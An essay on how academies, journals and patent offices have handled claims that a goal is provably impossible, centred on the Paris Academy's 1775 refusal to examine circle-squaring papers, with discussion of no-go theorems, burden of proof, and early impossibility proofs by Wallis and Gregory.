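# How scientific institutions have handled claims that a goal is provably impossible

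## What it means to claim that something is impossible

An impossibility claim is a statement that no method of a stated kind can reach a stated goal. Academies, journals, patent offices and funding bodies meet such claims in two situations. Sometimes a person claims to have done what experts hold to be impossible, as when an amateur sends in an exact construction of a square equal in area to a given circle, or an inventor applies for a patent on an engine that needs no fuel. At other times a person claims to have proved that others are pursuing an unreachable goal, and asks them to accept the proof and perhaps drop the goal.

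A referee who trusts an impossibility result does not have to find the mistake in an amateur's construction, because the result guarantees that there is one. Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, admits that professional mathematicians must strike amateurs as extraordinarily arrogant for this reason. The Paris Academy of Sciences did not have that guarantee when it decided in 1775 to stop examining circle-squaring papers, since the proof that ruler and compass cannot square the circle came only in the nineteenth century. When the submission is itself a claimed proof of impossibility, however, a referee has to read it and then ask whether the result it proves is the one people cared about.

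Arguments that nobody can align or control advanced AI require that second kind of judgement. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Control means keeping the system's effects within limits people set, whatever its aims.

### Four grounds for the claim

A claim of impossibility is most secure when it is a theorem about stated means. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Some angles, such as a right angle, can be divided this way, and the result covers only those two instruments, used as Euclid's postulates allow. Norton, in *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, describes another method, which tradition credits to Archimedes. It starts with a circle centred on the corner of the angle and two marks on the straightedge, one radius apart. The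 straightedge is then slid and turned until it passes through the point where one arm of the angle meets the circle, with one mark on the circle and the other on the extended line of the other arm. The angle at that outer mark is exactly a third of the original. This does not contradict Wantzel's theorem, because Euclid's postulates do not permit the sliding.

Other claims rest on a law of physics. Thermodynamics excludes a perpetual motion machine, which would deliver work indefinitely without an energy source or deliver more energy than it takes in. The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) pairs such machines with faster-than-light communication, which relativity excludes. The impossibility can follow from the law as rigorously as a theorem in geometry, but the law itself rests on experiment. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) concludes that physicists can never be certain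 that a thing is fundamentally impossible, only that it is impossible to the best of current knowledge. That is correct, but it applies equally to the best-tested law and the least-tested, so it gives an examiner no reason to spend time on any particular engine.

In computer science, a claim of impossibility often rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved conjecture that no algorithm solves some problem faster than a given bound. The standard one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause mentions at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm needs at least 2 to the power εn steps, for some fixed ε above zero,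 so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), which shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n.

By then hundreds of published results, perhaps thousands, depended on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older and more modest conjecture from 1990. That conjecture is also only an assumption, and in its 3-SAT form it rules out only running times of 2 to the power n^(1−ε). *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that the refutations are a reason to seek lower bounds that need no hypothesis. For general models of computation, however, such bounds are far beyond current techniques.

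The weakest ground for claiming that something is impossible is a long record of failure. Around AD 340, Pappus of Alexandria held that ruler and compass could not trisect the angle. He mentioned that earlier attempts had failed and made fun of a colleague who had tried, and according to Lützen, he never hinted that the claim needed a proof. Pappus was right, but no one could prove it for some fifteen centuries. People who called heavier-than-air flight impossible were wrong. A record of failure is better evidence when the search was thorough, and many amateurs repeating the same mistake do not make a search thorough. Walton (1988) argues in *Burden of Proof* that if a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a spy, it is reasonable to conclude for the time being that he is not one, but unreasonable to call it certain.

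### The form of an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem is an impossibility claim proved from explicit definitions and premises. Every such theorem can take the form "no method in class M achieves goal G under premises P." The claim covers methods in M that nobody has thought of yet, so no number of failed attempts can establish it.

Norton gives a small example that contains every part of an impossibility claim. The task is to fold a sheet of paper into exact thirds. The permitted folds all run in the same direction, and each one brings an edge or an existing crease onto another edge or crease. If the sheet has height 1, each fold puts a new crease halfway between two earlier lines, so after any finite number of folds every crease lies at a height k/2ⁿ, where k and n are whole numbers. A crease at one third would require 3k = 2ⁿ. But 2ⁿ is a product of twos, and a whole number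 has only one factorisation into primes, so no whole numbers k and n satisfy the equation.

Here M is the set of finite sequences of permitted folds, and G is a crease at exactly one third. P includes the idealised assumptions that paper has no thickness and that every fold bisects perfectly. Enlarging M removes the impossibility. With infinitely many folds, the heights 1/4, 1/4 + 1/16, 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on converge on one third. Slanted creases make one third easier still to reach. On a square sheet, the diagonal crease from the bottom left corner to the top right crosses a crease from the top left corner to the midpoint of the bottom edge at exactly one third of the height.

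Physicists tend to describe what they call "no-go theorems" as contradictions. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines such a theorem as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption has to be dropped. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) similarly treats impossibility theorems as contradictions among stated goals, and recommends looking for them early because they help researchers direct their efforts and manage risk.

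A contradiction does not determine which of its members we should drop. This is the main point of Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021), which divides the premises into physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, the framework of the proof, and background knowledge about the world. People who read a theorem as "G is impossible" have decided, often without noticing, that everything else on the list is more secure than G.

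### Three ways a theorem can lose its practical force

The simplest failure is an error in the proof, which leaves the claim unproved but does not refute it. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published an argument that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves the general equation of the fifth degree. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who had worked hard on that equation and had acknowledged that it might be unsolvable, did not respond. Ruffini's argument had a gap, but his conclusion was true, and Niels Henrik Abel gave a full proof in 1824.

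A valid proof can also rest on a premise that is false of the real case. The assumption that a real system or task satisfies the definitions in a theorem is a modelling premise, and the proof cannot vouch for it. "No proof is ever better than its assumptions," as Hossenfelder puts it. That sounds too obvious to need saying, yet Dardashti tells of a whole field that overlooked it. In the 1960s particle physicists hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, such as the one that exchanges protons and neutrons. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five listed conditions, the two kinds can only sit side by side without mixing, and much of the work stopped. Between 1971 and 1974 three groups mixed them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the three had set out to get round the theorem. They had simply used a more general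 kind of algebra, which had been in the mathematical literature since the 1950s. Coleman and Mandula had taken the ordinary kind for granted, and it was not among their five conditions. (Whether nature makes any use of supersymmetry is a separate question.)

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are excellent tools for developing theories but, at first, unreliable grounds for stopping research. The second claim goes a little further than the evidence, because Dardashti lists several theorems that physicists got around but does not count the ones that have stood, so the list gives no failure rate. The conclusion also fits physics better than geometry, where mathematicians stipulate the permitted tools and so cannot later discover that they were wrong about what those tools are.

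The third failure is that people want a weaker goal than G. Someone folding a letter does not need an exact third, and on a sheet of A4 the seventh permitted fold can put a crease within a millimetre of it. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, finds the same gap in quantum physics. No theory in which each particle carries its measurement results from the start can match the quantum predictions for certain measurements on three separated particles. But an engineer who only wants a machine that prints the same results can build one from ordinary parts by letting one measuring station send another a single bit. Cuffaro concludes that a theorem becomes a no-go result only in relation to a question.

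*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) describes a case from land management that involves both a false premise and a weaker goal. In the mid-1990s the United States Forest Service had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone National Forest, and to involve an oil company, local industries and government bodies that wanted different things. The task appeared impossible, because Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies a short list of democratic conditions.

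Arrow's proof assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but the required environmental statement arranged the plans along a natural scale. Majority voting among an odd number of voters produces a winner if each party has a favourite point on such a scale and likes plans less the further they lie from it. The Forest Service needed a plan that the parties would see as fair and would not challenge, rather than a rule that met all of Arrow's conditions. Freeborn and colleagues report that participatory planning has led to more sustainable plans.

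Refuting an impossibility claim can also matter less than it seems, because a theorem's goal can differ from a practical one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is complete, but it hasn't made anyone's software faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates when the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis would start to beat the best older methods. For general 3-SAT, even after Majdoddin's improvements, this would take about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. The observable universe has about 2 to the power 266 atoms. OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger inputs.

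### Burden of proof, presumption and prima facie case

Institutions usually have to decide before anyone knows who is right, so they need a rule for the meantime. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim with evidence or argument before anyone acts on it. Walton adds that the burden also sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other reasonably. Suppose a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books show no dress. The judge does not know what happened, and rules for the cleaner because the customer had the burden of proof. A receipt would have given her a prima facie case, which is enough initial evidence to oblige the other side to answer.

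A presumption is a conclusion that people may treat as true until there is evidence against it. For example, a court may presume that someone who has been missing for seven years without contact is dead, but the presumption ends if the person is found alive.

These ideas come from law, and their wider use has critics. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century churchman who brought them into the general theory of argument, advised disputants to settle first which side has the presumption and which the burden. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, finds the scheme arbitrary, a device for defending Whately's own religious beliefs. *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) discusses an objection from Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who think that theorists were too hasty in applying a courtroom notion to ordinary conversation. Their objection applies less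 to a patent office or a journal, which has procedures and must eventually decide yes or no, much like a court. Walker's objection is harder to answer, because whoever assigns the presumption can use it to favor a side they already support, and so should have a reason for where they place it.

How much proof a claim needs usually depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Courts recognise three standards: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal trials use the strictest because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than freeing a guilty one. Concern for safety can instead lower the standard. In Walton's example, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but is wise to assume so until he has checked.

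A scientific institution can sensibly require different amounts of proof for different decisions, because mistakes have different consequences. If a journal prints a mistaken argument, readers lose time and somebody can publish a correction. A funding body that drops a feasible project because of a flawed impossibility proof may never learn what it lost, since nobody will be working on the problem. A patent gives one party a legal power over everyone else, so there is good reason to put the burden of proof on the applicant. A regulator that wrongly permits something dangerous may be unable to undo the harm, so an argument too weak to establish the danger can still justify checking for it.

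## The Paris Academy stops examining circle-squaring papers, 1775

On 3 May 1775 the members of the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving papers on squaring the circle. This was a refusal rule, a standing rule to reject a whole class of submissions without examining each one. Such a rule goes further than placing the burden of proof on the author, because the institution will not examine any proof the author offers.

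The Academy had no proof that the problem was insoluble, though its members had long thought it was. Its memoirs for 1701 contain the remark that geometers would long ago have agreed that the quadrature was impossible if they dared to judge by strong likelihood instead of absolute proof. The Academy went on examining solutions for another 74 years. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, looks for the reasons in the Academy's manuscript minutes and in the papers people sent in.

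Jacob puts the number of these papers at more than 300 since 1686 and has identified about 150 authors. The French called them *quadrateurs*, usually with contempt. The English term is circle-squarer, meaning someone who claims an exact construction or an exact simple value of pi. Most circle-squarers in the seventeenth century were scholars, but those in the eighteenth included priests, army officers, a physician, a notary, a surveyor and a merchant's son who had lost his inheritance.

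The three hundred papers averaged fewer than four a year over ninety years, but they came in waves. They began arriving in larger numbers around 1740, declined in the late 1750s, when France was short of food and at war, and increased again after 1760. The astronomer Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat wrote all nine of the reports on circle-squaring that the Academy heard in 1768.

### How the Academy examined a paper

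The Academy's approval was the best guarantee of sound work an author could get. According to Chabot, Passeron and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction générale des éditeurs*, the Academy met at the Louvre for two hours on Wednesday and Saturday afternoons, and hardly any outsiders could attend. Most members belonged to one of six sections, three mathematical (geometry, astronomy and mechanics) and three physical (anatomy, chemistry and botany).

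When an outsider sent in a memoir, the Academy named one or more members as commissioners to review it. The author could not choose them. The commissioners wrote a report, on average within ten days, and read it out at a meeting, and the secretary entered it in the minutes. The minutes were not public, although authors sometimes found out what was in them. The Academy generally declined to judge printed books, on the ground that the public was already judging them.

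Some reports consisted of little more than the stock phrase that the author did not know "the state of the question". In 1750 Patrick d'Arcy reported that Thibault, a self-described engineer and architect, knew as little geometry as arithmetic. Thibault had rolled a cardboard disc along a straight line and concluded that a circle of diameter 19 has a circumference of 60.

Other commissioners examined papers more closely. In 1767 Alexandre Pingré wrote four pages on a formula by a man named Chimoni, testing it on three chords of a circle of diameter 1. The 90-degree chord gave a circumference of 3.1463, the 60-degree chord 3.1425, and the 36-degree chord 3.1417. The true value is a little under 3.1416. The results improved as the chord got shorter, so Chimoni had mistaken an approximation for an exact rule.

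### Whether to teach or to refuse

Pingré, Jeaurat and the mathematician Étienne Bézout wanted the author of a paper to learn something. Jacob connects their patience with the Enlightenment belief that anyone can rise through knowledge. Bézout showed this patience in 1759, when he wrote two pages about Isambart, who held that pi is exactly 22/7 for one kind of circle, 21/7 for a second and 23/7 for a third.

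Jean le Rond d'Alembert, co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, came to think that reports on circle-squaring papers were useless. Between 1742 and 1745 he wrote six on the work of Ancelot, a member of a religious order who submitted ten memoirs containing slight variations of the same error. After the tenth, the Academy refused to examine any more from him. In January 1746 d'Alembert rejected another author's paper by writing "this paper is worthless" on the manuscript. In 1750 he took 87 days to write four lines on a paper by Barthélemy, although its flaw was easy to state. Barthélemy's proof that two areas were equal began with an assumption equivalent to that conclusion.

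Those who tried to teach circle-squarers had little success. In the winter of 1753–54 the astronomer Cassini explained the problem to Seguin, a lawyer from Rennes, who admitted that he had not understood it and then sent a new solution. Cassini wrote again. Seguin replied that he had only vague notions of geometry and ought to keep quiet, then sent another letter defending his value. According to the final report, he had mistaken the division of the circle into 360 degrees for a fact about its nature.

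Jacob's *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières* describes the case of Robert Basselin, an emeritus professor of philosophy in Paris who published a quadrature in 1735. The Academy bent its rules to examine his printed book, and it did so twice. For the second report, Alexis Clairaut, one of the best mathematicians in France, met with Basselin many times and identified the exact error in his argument, which treated four areas as an arithmetic progression when only three of them formed one. This did not persuade Basselin, whose value for pi, about 3.1416, was at least plausible. A learned journal then devoted twenty pages to the book. In 1742 Basselin sent the Academy another paper but received no answer.

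### Cheaper ways to say no

Well before 1775 the Academy was spending less effort on these papers. A paper on a learned subject could get four or five commissioners, but one on circle-squaring never got more than two, and after 1745 it usually got one. Some papers got none. According to Jacob, a third of the memoirs that the Academy "forgot" in 1754 were about squaring the circle. Commissioners also tried being rude, and even Bézout described one author's letters as continual drivel.

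In 1754 Jean-Étienne Montucla published a history of the problem, partly hoping to reduce the number of attempted solutions. Jacob suspects that the Academy was behind the book. It celebrated the new calculus and was far too hard for the people Montucla hoped to discourage, many of whom barely knew Euclid.

François Nicole's tables of polygons were more useful. A circle's circumference is longer than the perimeter of any regular polygon drawn inside it and shorter than that of any drawn around it. If the diameter is 1, the circumference is pi, so pi lies between the two perimeters. Archimedes had used this method to show that pi lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. Polygons with more sides give closer limits, and any claimed value outside those limits is wrong, whatever argument led to it.

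Nicole had first used the method in 1727 against Jacques Mathulon, a physician in Lyon who had deposited money with a notary for anyone who could prove him wrong. Nicole gave the winnings to the Lyon hospital, but Mathulon disputed the payment, and a court awarded the 1,000 écus to the poor. As Jacob points out, Nicole had shown that the result was false but not where Mathulon's reasoning went wrong, so it is not surprising that Mathulon felt he had not been answered.

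In 1751 Nicole produced a fuller version of the tables, meant for circle-squarers as well as for the commissioners. A commissioner could now look up a claimed value and reject it without calculation. That year Nicole and d'Arcy used the tables to reject a value for pi of 69/22, or about 3.136, from an author who called himself Clavius. The tables contained an inscribed polygon with a perimeter of 3.139, and a circle's circumference cannot be less than the perimeter of a polygon inside it.

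The tables let the commissioners rule out proposed values of pi one at a time, with the certainty an impossibility theorem would have given, and this was often enough. For values very close to pi, they could use the 128 digits that Thomas Fantet de Lagny, a member of the Academy, had calculated. Jeaurat used Lagny's number repeatedly.

### Clerget's fraction

The hardest test of the tables came from a man named Clerget, who had published a quadrature anonymously in The Hague in 1748 and sent a new version to the Academy in 1751. Clerget calculated two series of approximations side by side, one starting from Archimedes' limits and the other from those of Adriaan Metius. When the two agreed to ten figures, he stopped and declared that he had the exact value:

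pi = 672416761/214036900

This comes to 3.1415926927. (Jacob prints 3.14159293, which must be a slip, because Nicole found the error in the eighth decimal place and 3.14159293 is already wrong in the seventh.) Clerget said his value was exact. It is a superb approximation, but for a circle the size of the Earth's equator it would give a circumference wrong by about half a metre.

Nicole followed the calculation through 24 pages and, if Clerget reported him correctly, found no arithmetical mistake. Clerget's error was to treat agreement between two approximations as proof of exactness. To show that the result was false, Nicole doubled the sides of a hexagon twelve times, which gives a polygon with 24,576 sides. He found that such a polygon, drawn around a circle of diameter 1, has a perimeter of less than 3.141592670764454. The circle lies inside the polygon, so its circumference must be shorter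 than that perimeter. Clerget's value for the circumference is about 0.00000002 longer than the perimeter, so it is too large.

Clerget replied in 1752 with 65 pages, some of them addressed to critics in Berlin and Montpellier. One of his objections was reasonable in principle. Each doubling requires a square root, and Nicole had dropped the last digits of each root. If every root is slightly too small, the calculated polygon is too small as well, and it might cut the circle instead of enclosing it. But the size of the error depends on how much Nicole dropped, and he had worked to sixteen figures to be sure of eight. The true perimeter of the polygon is 3.141592670702. Nicole's figure was slightly larger than this, so correcting it makes Clerget's position a little worse.

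### The vote of 3 May 1775

The paper that led to the vote came from Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the duke of Orléans, who had already had one harsh report. La Frainaye now claimed that pi is 256/81, or about 3.1605. Archimedes had excluded that value two thousand years earlier. La Frainaye reached it with the help of a private definition, by which the square root of a number is one eighth of the number. (This is true of 64.)

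According to the minutes, the members considered whether to keep receiving papers on this subject "and on some other similar ones", since examining them took considerable time and yielded nothing. They voted to stop receiving or examining any memoir on the quadrature of the circle, and the resolution in the minutes covers no other problem. When the Academy published its decision in the *Histoire*, the historical part of its volume for 1775, it extended the ban to doubling the cube (constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one), trisecting the angle, and any machine presented as a perpetual motion.

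The Academy had seen odder papers than La Frainaye's, and Jacob gives other reasons why it acted in 1775 rather than 1750. D'Alembert, whom Jacob regards as the originator of the ban, had thought the reports pointless for 25 years. The Academy had kept examining the papers largely because Jeaurat was willing to do it. He wrote or co-wrote about thirty reports between 1764 and March 1775, but in 1775 he took over the Academy's astronomical yearbook and had much less time. Other members were also busier, and several circle-squarers had become aggressive. One of them, Maure, had been pestering the Academy for 15 years.

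### The Academy's reasons

The Academy gave four reasons for its ban on circle-squaring papers, only one of them mathematical. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had each argued that no general rule of a certain algebraic kind gives the area of every sector of a circle. The Academy inferred from this that the whole circle probably could not be squared either. The inference is weak because a problem with no general solution can still have easy special cases. A right angle, for example, can be trisected with straightedge and compass, even though no such method works for every angle. Johann Heinrich Lambert's 1768 proof that pi is not a fraction would have immediately refuted the claims of La Frainaye and Clerget, but few people had taken notice of it.

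The Academy relied more heavily on experience. More than 70 years had convinced it that criticising false quadratures was useless and that nobody could talk their authors out of them. The cases of Ancelot, Seguin, Basselin and Clerget all support this conclusion. But the archive is biased towards such people, because an author who accepted a report had no reason to write again. Three hundred papers came from about 150 authors, an average of two each. Some authors sent many more than two, so a good number must have written once and stopped. Nobody knows how many of those had understood their mistake and how many had given up.

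The Academy also wanted to end a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for squaring the circle. In one story, the emperor Charles V had offered 100,000 écus, but Jacob found no basis for it. Another story grew out of a real bequest. Jean-Baptiste Rouillé de Meslay, a rich magistrate who died in 1715, left the Academy annuities of 4,000 and 1,000 livres to fund two prizes, one for work on the motion of the planets and the nature of light, the other for better ways to find longitude at sea. His son contested the will, arguing that the research it called for was chimerical, exhausted or useless, and lost in 1717. That November the *Nouvelles littéraires* falsely reported that the magistrate had also left 10,000 livres for work on squaring the circle. Within six months a man wrote to the Academy claiming to have solved both that problem and the longitude problem, and asking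 for the prize.

By Jacob's count, about one circle-squarer in ten asked for a reward, so the rumour of a prize did circulate, but it explains only part of the flow of submissions. The rumour persisted after the Academy's declaration. In 1785 Pierre Lanous, who had been too poor to go to school, wrote to the Academy that he had squared the circle after five years of effort and had heard that there was a prize. According to Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion*, many Americans in 1852 still believed that the French Academy and the Royal Society in London had standing offers for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion.

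Finally, the Academy appealed to humanity, maintaining that the obsession disturbed the order of society and had been disastrous for several families. Jacob tests this against the 150 authors and finds that barely ten behaved unreasonably in defence of their work. None of them threatened public order. The claim about families is easier to believe. Mathulon lost his wager. The Chevalier de Causans, a colonel, issued about thirty pamphlets and letters between 1753 and 1760 and opened a subscription to publish his solutions. The king had to intervene to save him from the courts and ruin.

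Jacob concludes that the Academy avoided giving its underlying reason, which was that nearly every competent mathematician was certain the problem had no solution. Geometers did not announce theorems without proof, so the Academy defended the ban mostly on grounds of time, rumour and public welfare. This was prudent, since a decision about how to use members' time would not become wrong if the problem later turned out to be solvable.

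### The case against perpetual motion

The Academy had received schemes for perpetual motion from its earliest years. Bertrand, in *L'Académie des sciences et les académiciens de 1666 à 1793*, writes that it then heard an outside inventor once or twice a year at most, usually one with a powerful patron. Some proposed ways to remove salt from seawater, and others presented fanciful devices for producing force without consuming any.

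The Academy was bolder about perpetual motion than it had been about the circle, and declared it absolutely impossible. It argued that even without friction and air resistance, which in practice bring every machine to rest, a motive force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. If a finite force produces an effect forever, the effect in any finite time must be infinitely small. A body moving without friction would keep moving forever, but only as long as it did not act on other bodies, and inventors wanted machines that would drive something. The Academy added that the search was expensive, had ruined families, and had used up the talents of mechanics who could have done valuable work.

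This argument depends almost entirely on the premise that an effect cannot exceed its cause. An inventor who believed in a machine that gives out more than it takes in would have denied that premise. The Academy was generalising from the mechanics it knew, and physicists gave the premise an exact form only in the nineteenth century, when they established the conservation of energy.

An encyclopaedia article of the same period, *Perpetual Movement*, argues differently and more cautiously, concluding only that "there is reason to think" such a movement impossible. It accepts that a collision can increase the total amount of motion if direction is ignored, but says the gain is always equal in opposite directions. Suppose a perfectly elastic ball of mass 1 moving at speed 1 strikes a ball of mass 3 at rest. The light ball bounces back at speed 1/2 and the heavy one moves forward at speed 1/2.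 Mass times speed totals 1 before the collision and 2 afterwards, with 1/2 from the light ball and 3/2 from the heavy one. But the light ball is now moving backwards, so the net forward motion is 3/2 minus 1/2, which is still 1.

That rule is correct, but it does not by itself exclude a perpetual motion machine. A wheel turning on a fixed axle has no net motion in any direction, however fast it turns, so the rule does not prevent it from speeding up.

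### The critics

Clerget had complained in 1752 that Nicole, the commissioner, was both judge and party because he was comparing Clerget's result with his own. Clerget argued that an academician's word should count for no more than anyone else's in what he called the temple of geometrical truths. This objection fails against Nicole's refutation, because anyone with enough patience could repeat the calculation without having to trust Nicole. It works better against d'Alembert's four lines on Barthélemy, which gave readers nothing to check.

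In February 1775, a few weeks before the vote, a royal notary named Dumont complained to the marquis de Condorcet, then secretary of the Academy, that he had received no reply to his letter. Dumont argued that because academies exist to advance the sciences, people have a right to write to them, and academies must at least acknowledge what they receive. He added that he could complain to a magistrate to have the procedure corrected, not to get his work approved. His demand was modest and fair. A published rule improved on the Academy's habit of quietly losing papers in one respect, because authors could now know in advance that nobody would read their work.

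Simon Linguet, a disbarred lawyer turned journalist, attacked the ban in print in 1779. He accepted that the Academy was a court of science but objected that a court may not refuse to hear cases. He compared the ban to a synod resolving to stop answering questions from the clergy of its diocese. Linguet admitted that his geometry was too rusty to judge any particular solution. He also suggested that the Academy was protecting a large sum of money it held, repeating the Rouillé de Meslay rumour.

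The Academy's most persistent opponent, Le Roberger de Vausenville, went to court over that rumour. He had invented a machine for printing music paper and had been an official correspondent of the Academy in Rouen, but lost the title when he moved to Paris. Jeaurat and his colleague Jacques Cousin rejected his quadrature in January 1775, saying that its fundamental proposition was false. In June 1779 he sued both men and d'Alembert for 150,000 livres, which he believed Rouillé de Meslay had left for the discovery. The astronomer Lalande replied in the *Journal de Paris* that he had the printed will and that it did not mention squaring the circle. The case never reached a judgment.

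Vausenville was wrong about the money, but he and Linguet had a point about the ban itself. The Academy received royal privileges in return for services that included judging submitted work. Jean-Sylvain Bailly, an astronomer and later the first mayor of Paris, had given the best reply in a report of 1769. He agreed that the Academy must listen to everyone, but argued that if it let circle-squarers reopen its judgments and gave them new commissioners each time, every member would have to take a turn before the circle-squarers were convinced.

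Bailly's reply justifies limiting appeals, but not the Academy's later decision to stop examining the papers. The Academy could have kept a short first examination and refused to discuss the result, as it had done with Ancelot in 1745. With Nicole's tables and Lagny's digits, a first check of a claimed value of pi took minutes, while the correspondence that followed took much longer.

### The rule in practice

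Papers continued to arrive. In 1779 Christophe Doniat, an old soldier who had become a surveyor, sent five pages on two kinds of quadrature and asked for enough money to buy clothes. In his letter, which the minutes do not mention, he added that the army still owed him 36 florins from Prague, where he had served in 1742.

The Academy did not apply the ban strictly. As worded, the rule covered any paper about the quadrature, even one that proved it impossible and so could have justified the ban. Yet in May 1777 Cousin examined a memoir by Villarmois titled *On the Impossibility of the Quadrature of the Circle*. Jacob supposes that the title had raised hopes of a real demonstration. Villarmois turned out to believe that points are perfectly round, indivisible bodies, and Cousin wrote that it was sad to have to report such extravagances to the Academy.

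Jacob believes that learned bodies all over Europe adopted the Paris rule, but found no similar decision in the publications of the Royal Society or the Berlin Academy. The one documented case is Lyon. In August 1783 the abbé Roux, who had read a printed quadrature by a priest named Balleur, told the academy there that the work was a delirium. Despite this verdict, the academy decided to spare Balleur's feelings by writing that, following the example of Paris, it no longer judged work on the subject.

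## What had been proved before 1775, and what was proved after

The academicians who voted in 1775 were right that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, but no one proved it until 1882. By 1775, mathematicians had been attempting impossibility proofs for a century, but most of these concerned a different problem. Lützen (2014), in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite*, examines four of the attempts, by John Wallis, James Gregory, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Isaac Newton.

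All four asked whether the area of a circle has an algebraic formula, one built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking roots. None worked directly on ruler and compass, but a ruler and compass can only do arithmetic and take square roots, so a proof that no such formula exists would also have shown that they cannot square the circle.

### The whole circle and the sector

The ancient problem was to square the whole circle. Seventeenth-century mathematicians were more interested in sectors, the slices between two radii, and wanted a rule for finding the area of any sector from its radius and chord. They called this the indefinite quadrature and called the ancient problem the definite quadrature.

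A formula for the area of every sector would also give the area of the whole circle, since a quarter circle is a sector. But the lack of a general formula does not rule out a formula for the whole circle. Leibniz illustrated this in 1684 with an algebraic curve whose total area was algebraic, although no algebraic formula gave the area of an arbitrary part of it.

Wallis, an Oxford professor, tried to deal with the whole circle in 1656. He divided the radius of a quarter circle into equal parts, drew the height of the arc at each division, and compared the average height with the radius. As the parts become smaller, this ratio approaches pi/4. With ten parts it is

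(24 + 3√11 + 4√6 + √91 + 2√21 + 5√3 + √51 + √19)/110

which is about 0.751, while pi/4 is about 0.785. More parts bring in more square roots, and these hardly ever combine. Wallis concluded that with infinitely many parts the ratio "seems wholly inexpressible".

The same book gives a good reason to doubt this. If the curve is the parabola y = √x instead of a circle, the ratio is (√0 + √1 + … + √n) divided by (n + 1)√n. This has just as many awkward roots, yet as n grows it approaches exactly 2/3. Wallis had noticed this and found it amazing. He later added that if pi could be written with finitely many roots, infinitely many other sums would have to reduce to those same roots, which he thought was too much to hope for. But many of the sums in his own table reduce to plain fractions, and Lützen is not surprised that other mathematicians were unconvinced.

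In 1656 Wallis called the result an "opinion or conjecture". In 1668 he called it a demonstration and complained that Gregory had published a similar claim without mentioning him.

### Gregory's proof of 1667

Gregory was a Scot in his late twenties when he published *Vera circuli et hyperbolae quadratura* in Padua. He wrote in the preface that algebra's task was to solve problems and, where necessary, to prove that they have no solution. Lützen thinks this may be the first publication to treat impossibility theorems as a field of mathematics in their own right.

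Gregory's proof starts with two figures. The triangle formed by a sector's two radii and its chord lies inside the sector. Call its area I₁. The tangents at the two ends of the arc form, with the radii, a four-sided figure that encloses the sector. Call its area C₁. The sector's own area, S, lies between the two. Halving the arc and repeating the construction on each half gives a larger inner figure, I₂, and a smaller outer one, C₂. Gregory proved that

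I₂ = √(C₁I₁) and C₂ = 2C₁I₂/(C₁ + I₂)

and that the same rule leads from each pair to the next. For a quarter circle of radius 1 the pairs are 0.5 and 1, then 0.707 and 0.828, then 0.765 and 0.796. They close in on pi/4.

Gregory then asked whether algebra could find the limit of this process directly. It can if some algebraic expression keeps the same value at every step. Suppose, for example, that the rule replaced two numbers x and y with (x + y)/2 and 2xy/(x + y). The product of the pair would never change, and since both numbers approach the same limit L, we would have L² = xy. Gregory argued that no such expression exists for his process, meaning no f with f(I₁, C₁) = f(I₂, C₂).

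To get rid of the square root he wrote I₁ as u²(u + v) and C₁ as v²(u + v). Then I₂ is uv(u + v) and C₂ is 2uv², so f would have to satisfy

f(u³ + u²v, uv² + v³) = f(u²v + uv², 2uv²)

for all u and v. The left side has a u³ in it, and the right side has nothing higher than u². Gregory concluded that whatever f is, the left side will contain higher powers of u than the right, and more terms, so the two can never be equal.

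### The quarrel with Huygens

Christiaan Huygens, the leading mathematician of the day, received a copy of Gregory's work before publication. According to *The Impossibility of Squaring the Circle in the 17th Century*, Hunacek's (2019) review of a book by Davide Crippa, Huygens criticised the work publicly instead of replying to Gregory directly. His review appeared in the *Journal des Sçavans* on 2 July 1668.

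Huygens correctly objected that Gregory had not shown that f cannot exist, although the counterexample Huygens offered was wrong. When an expression contains divisions and subtractions, the highest powers can cancel. Gregory tried to repair the argument in letters, where he claimed that f would lead to an equation with infinitely many solutions. Lützen points out that, if this reasoning were valid, it would also exclude the examples in which Gregory had used his method successfully.

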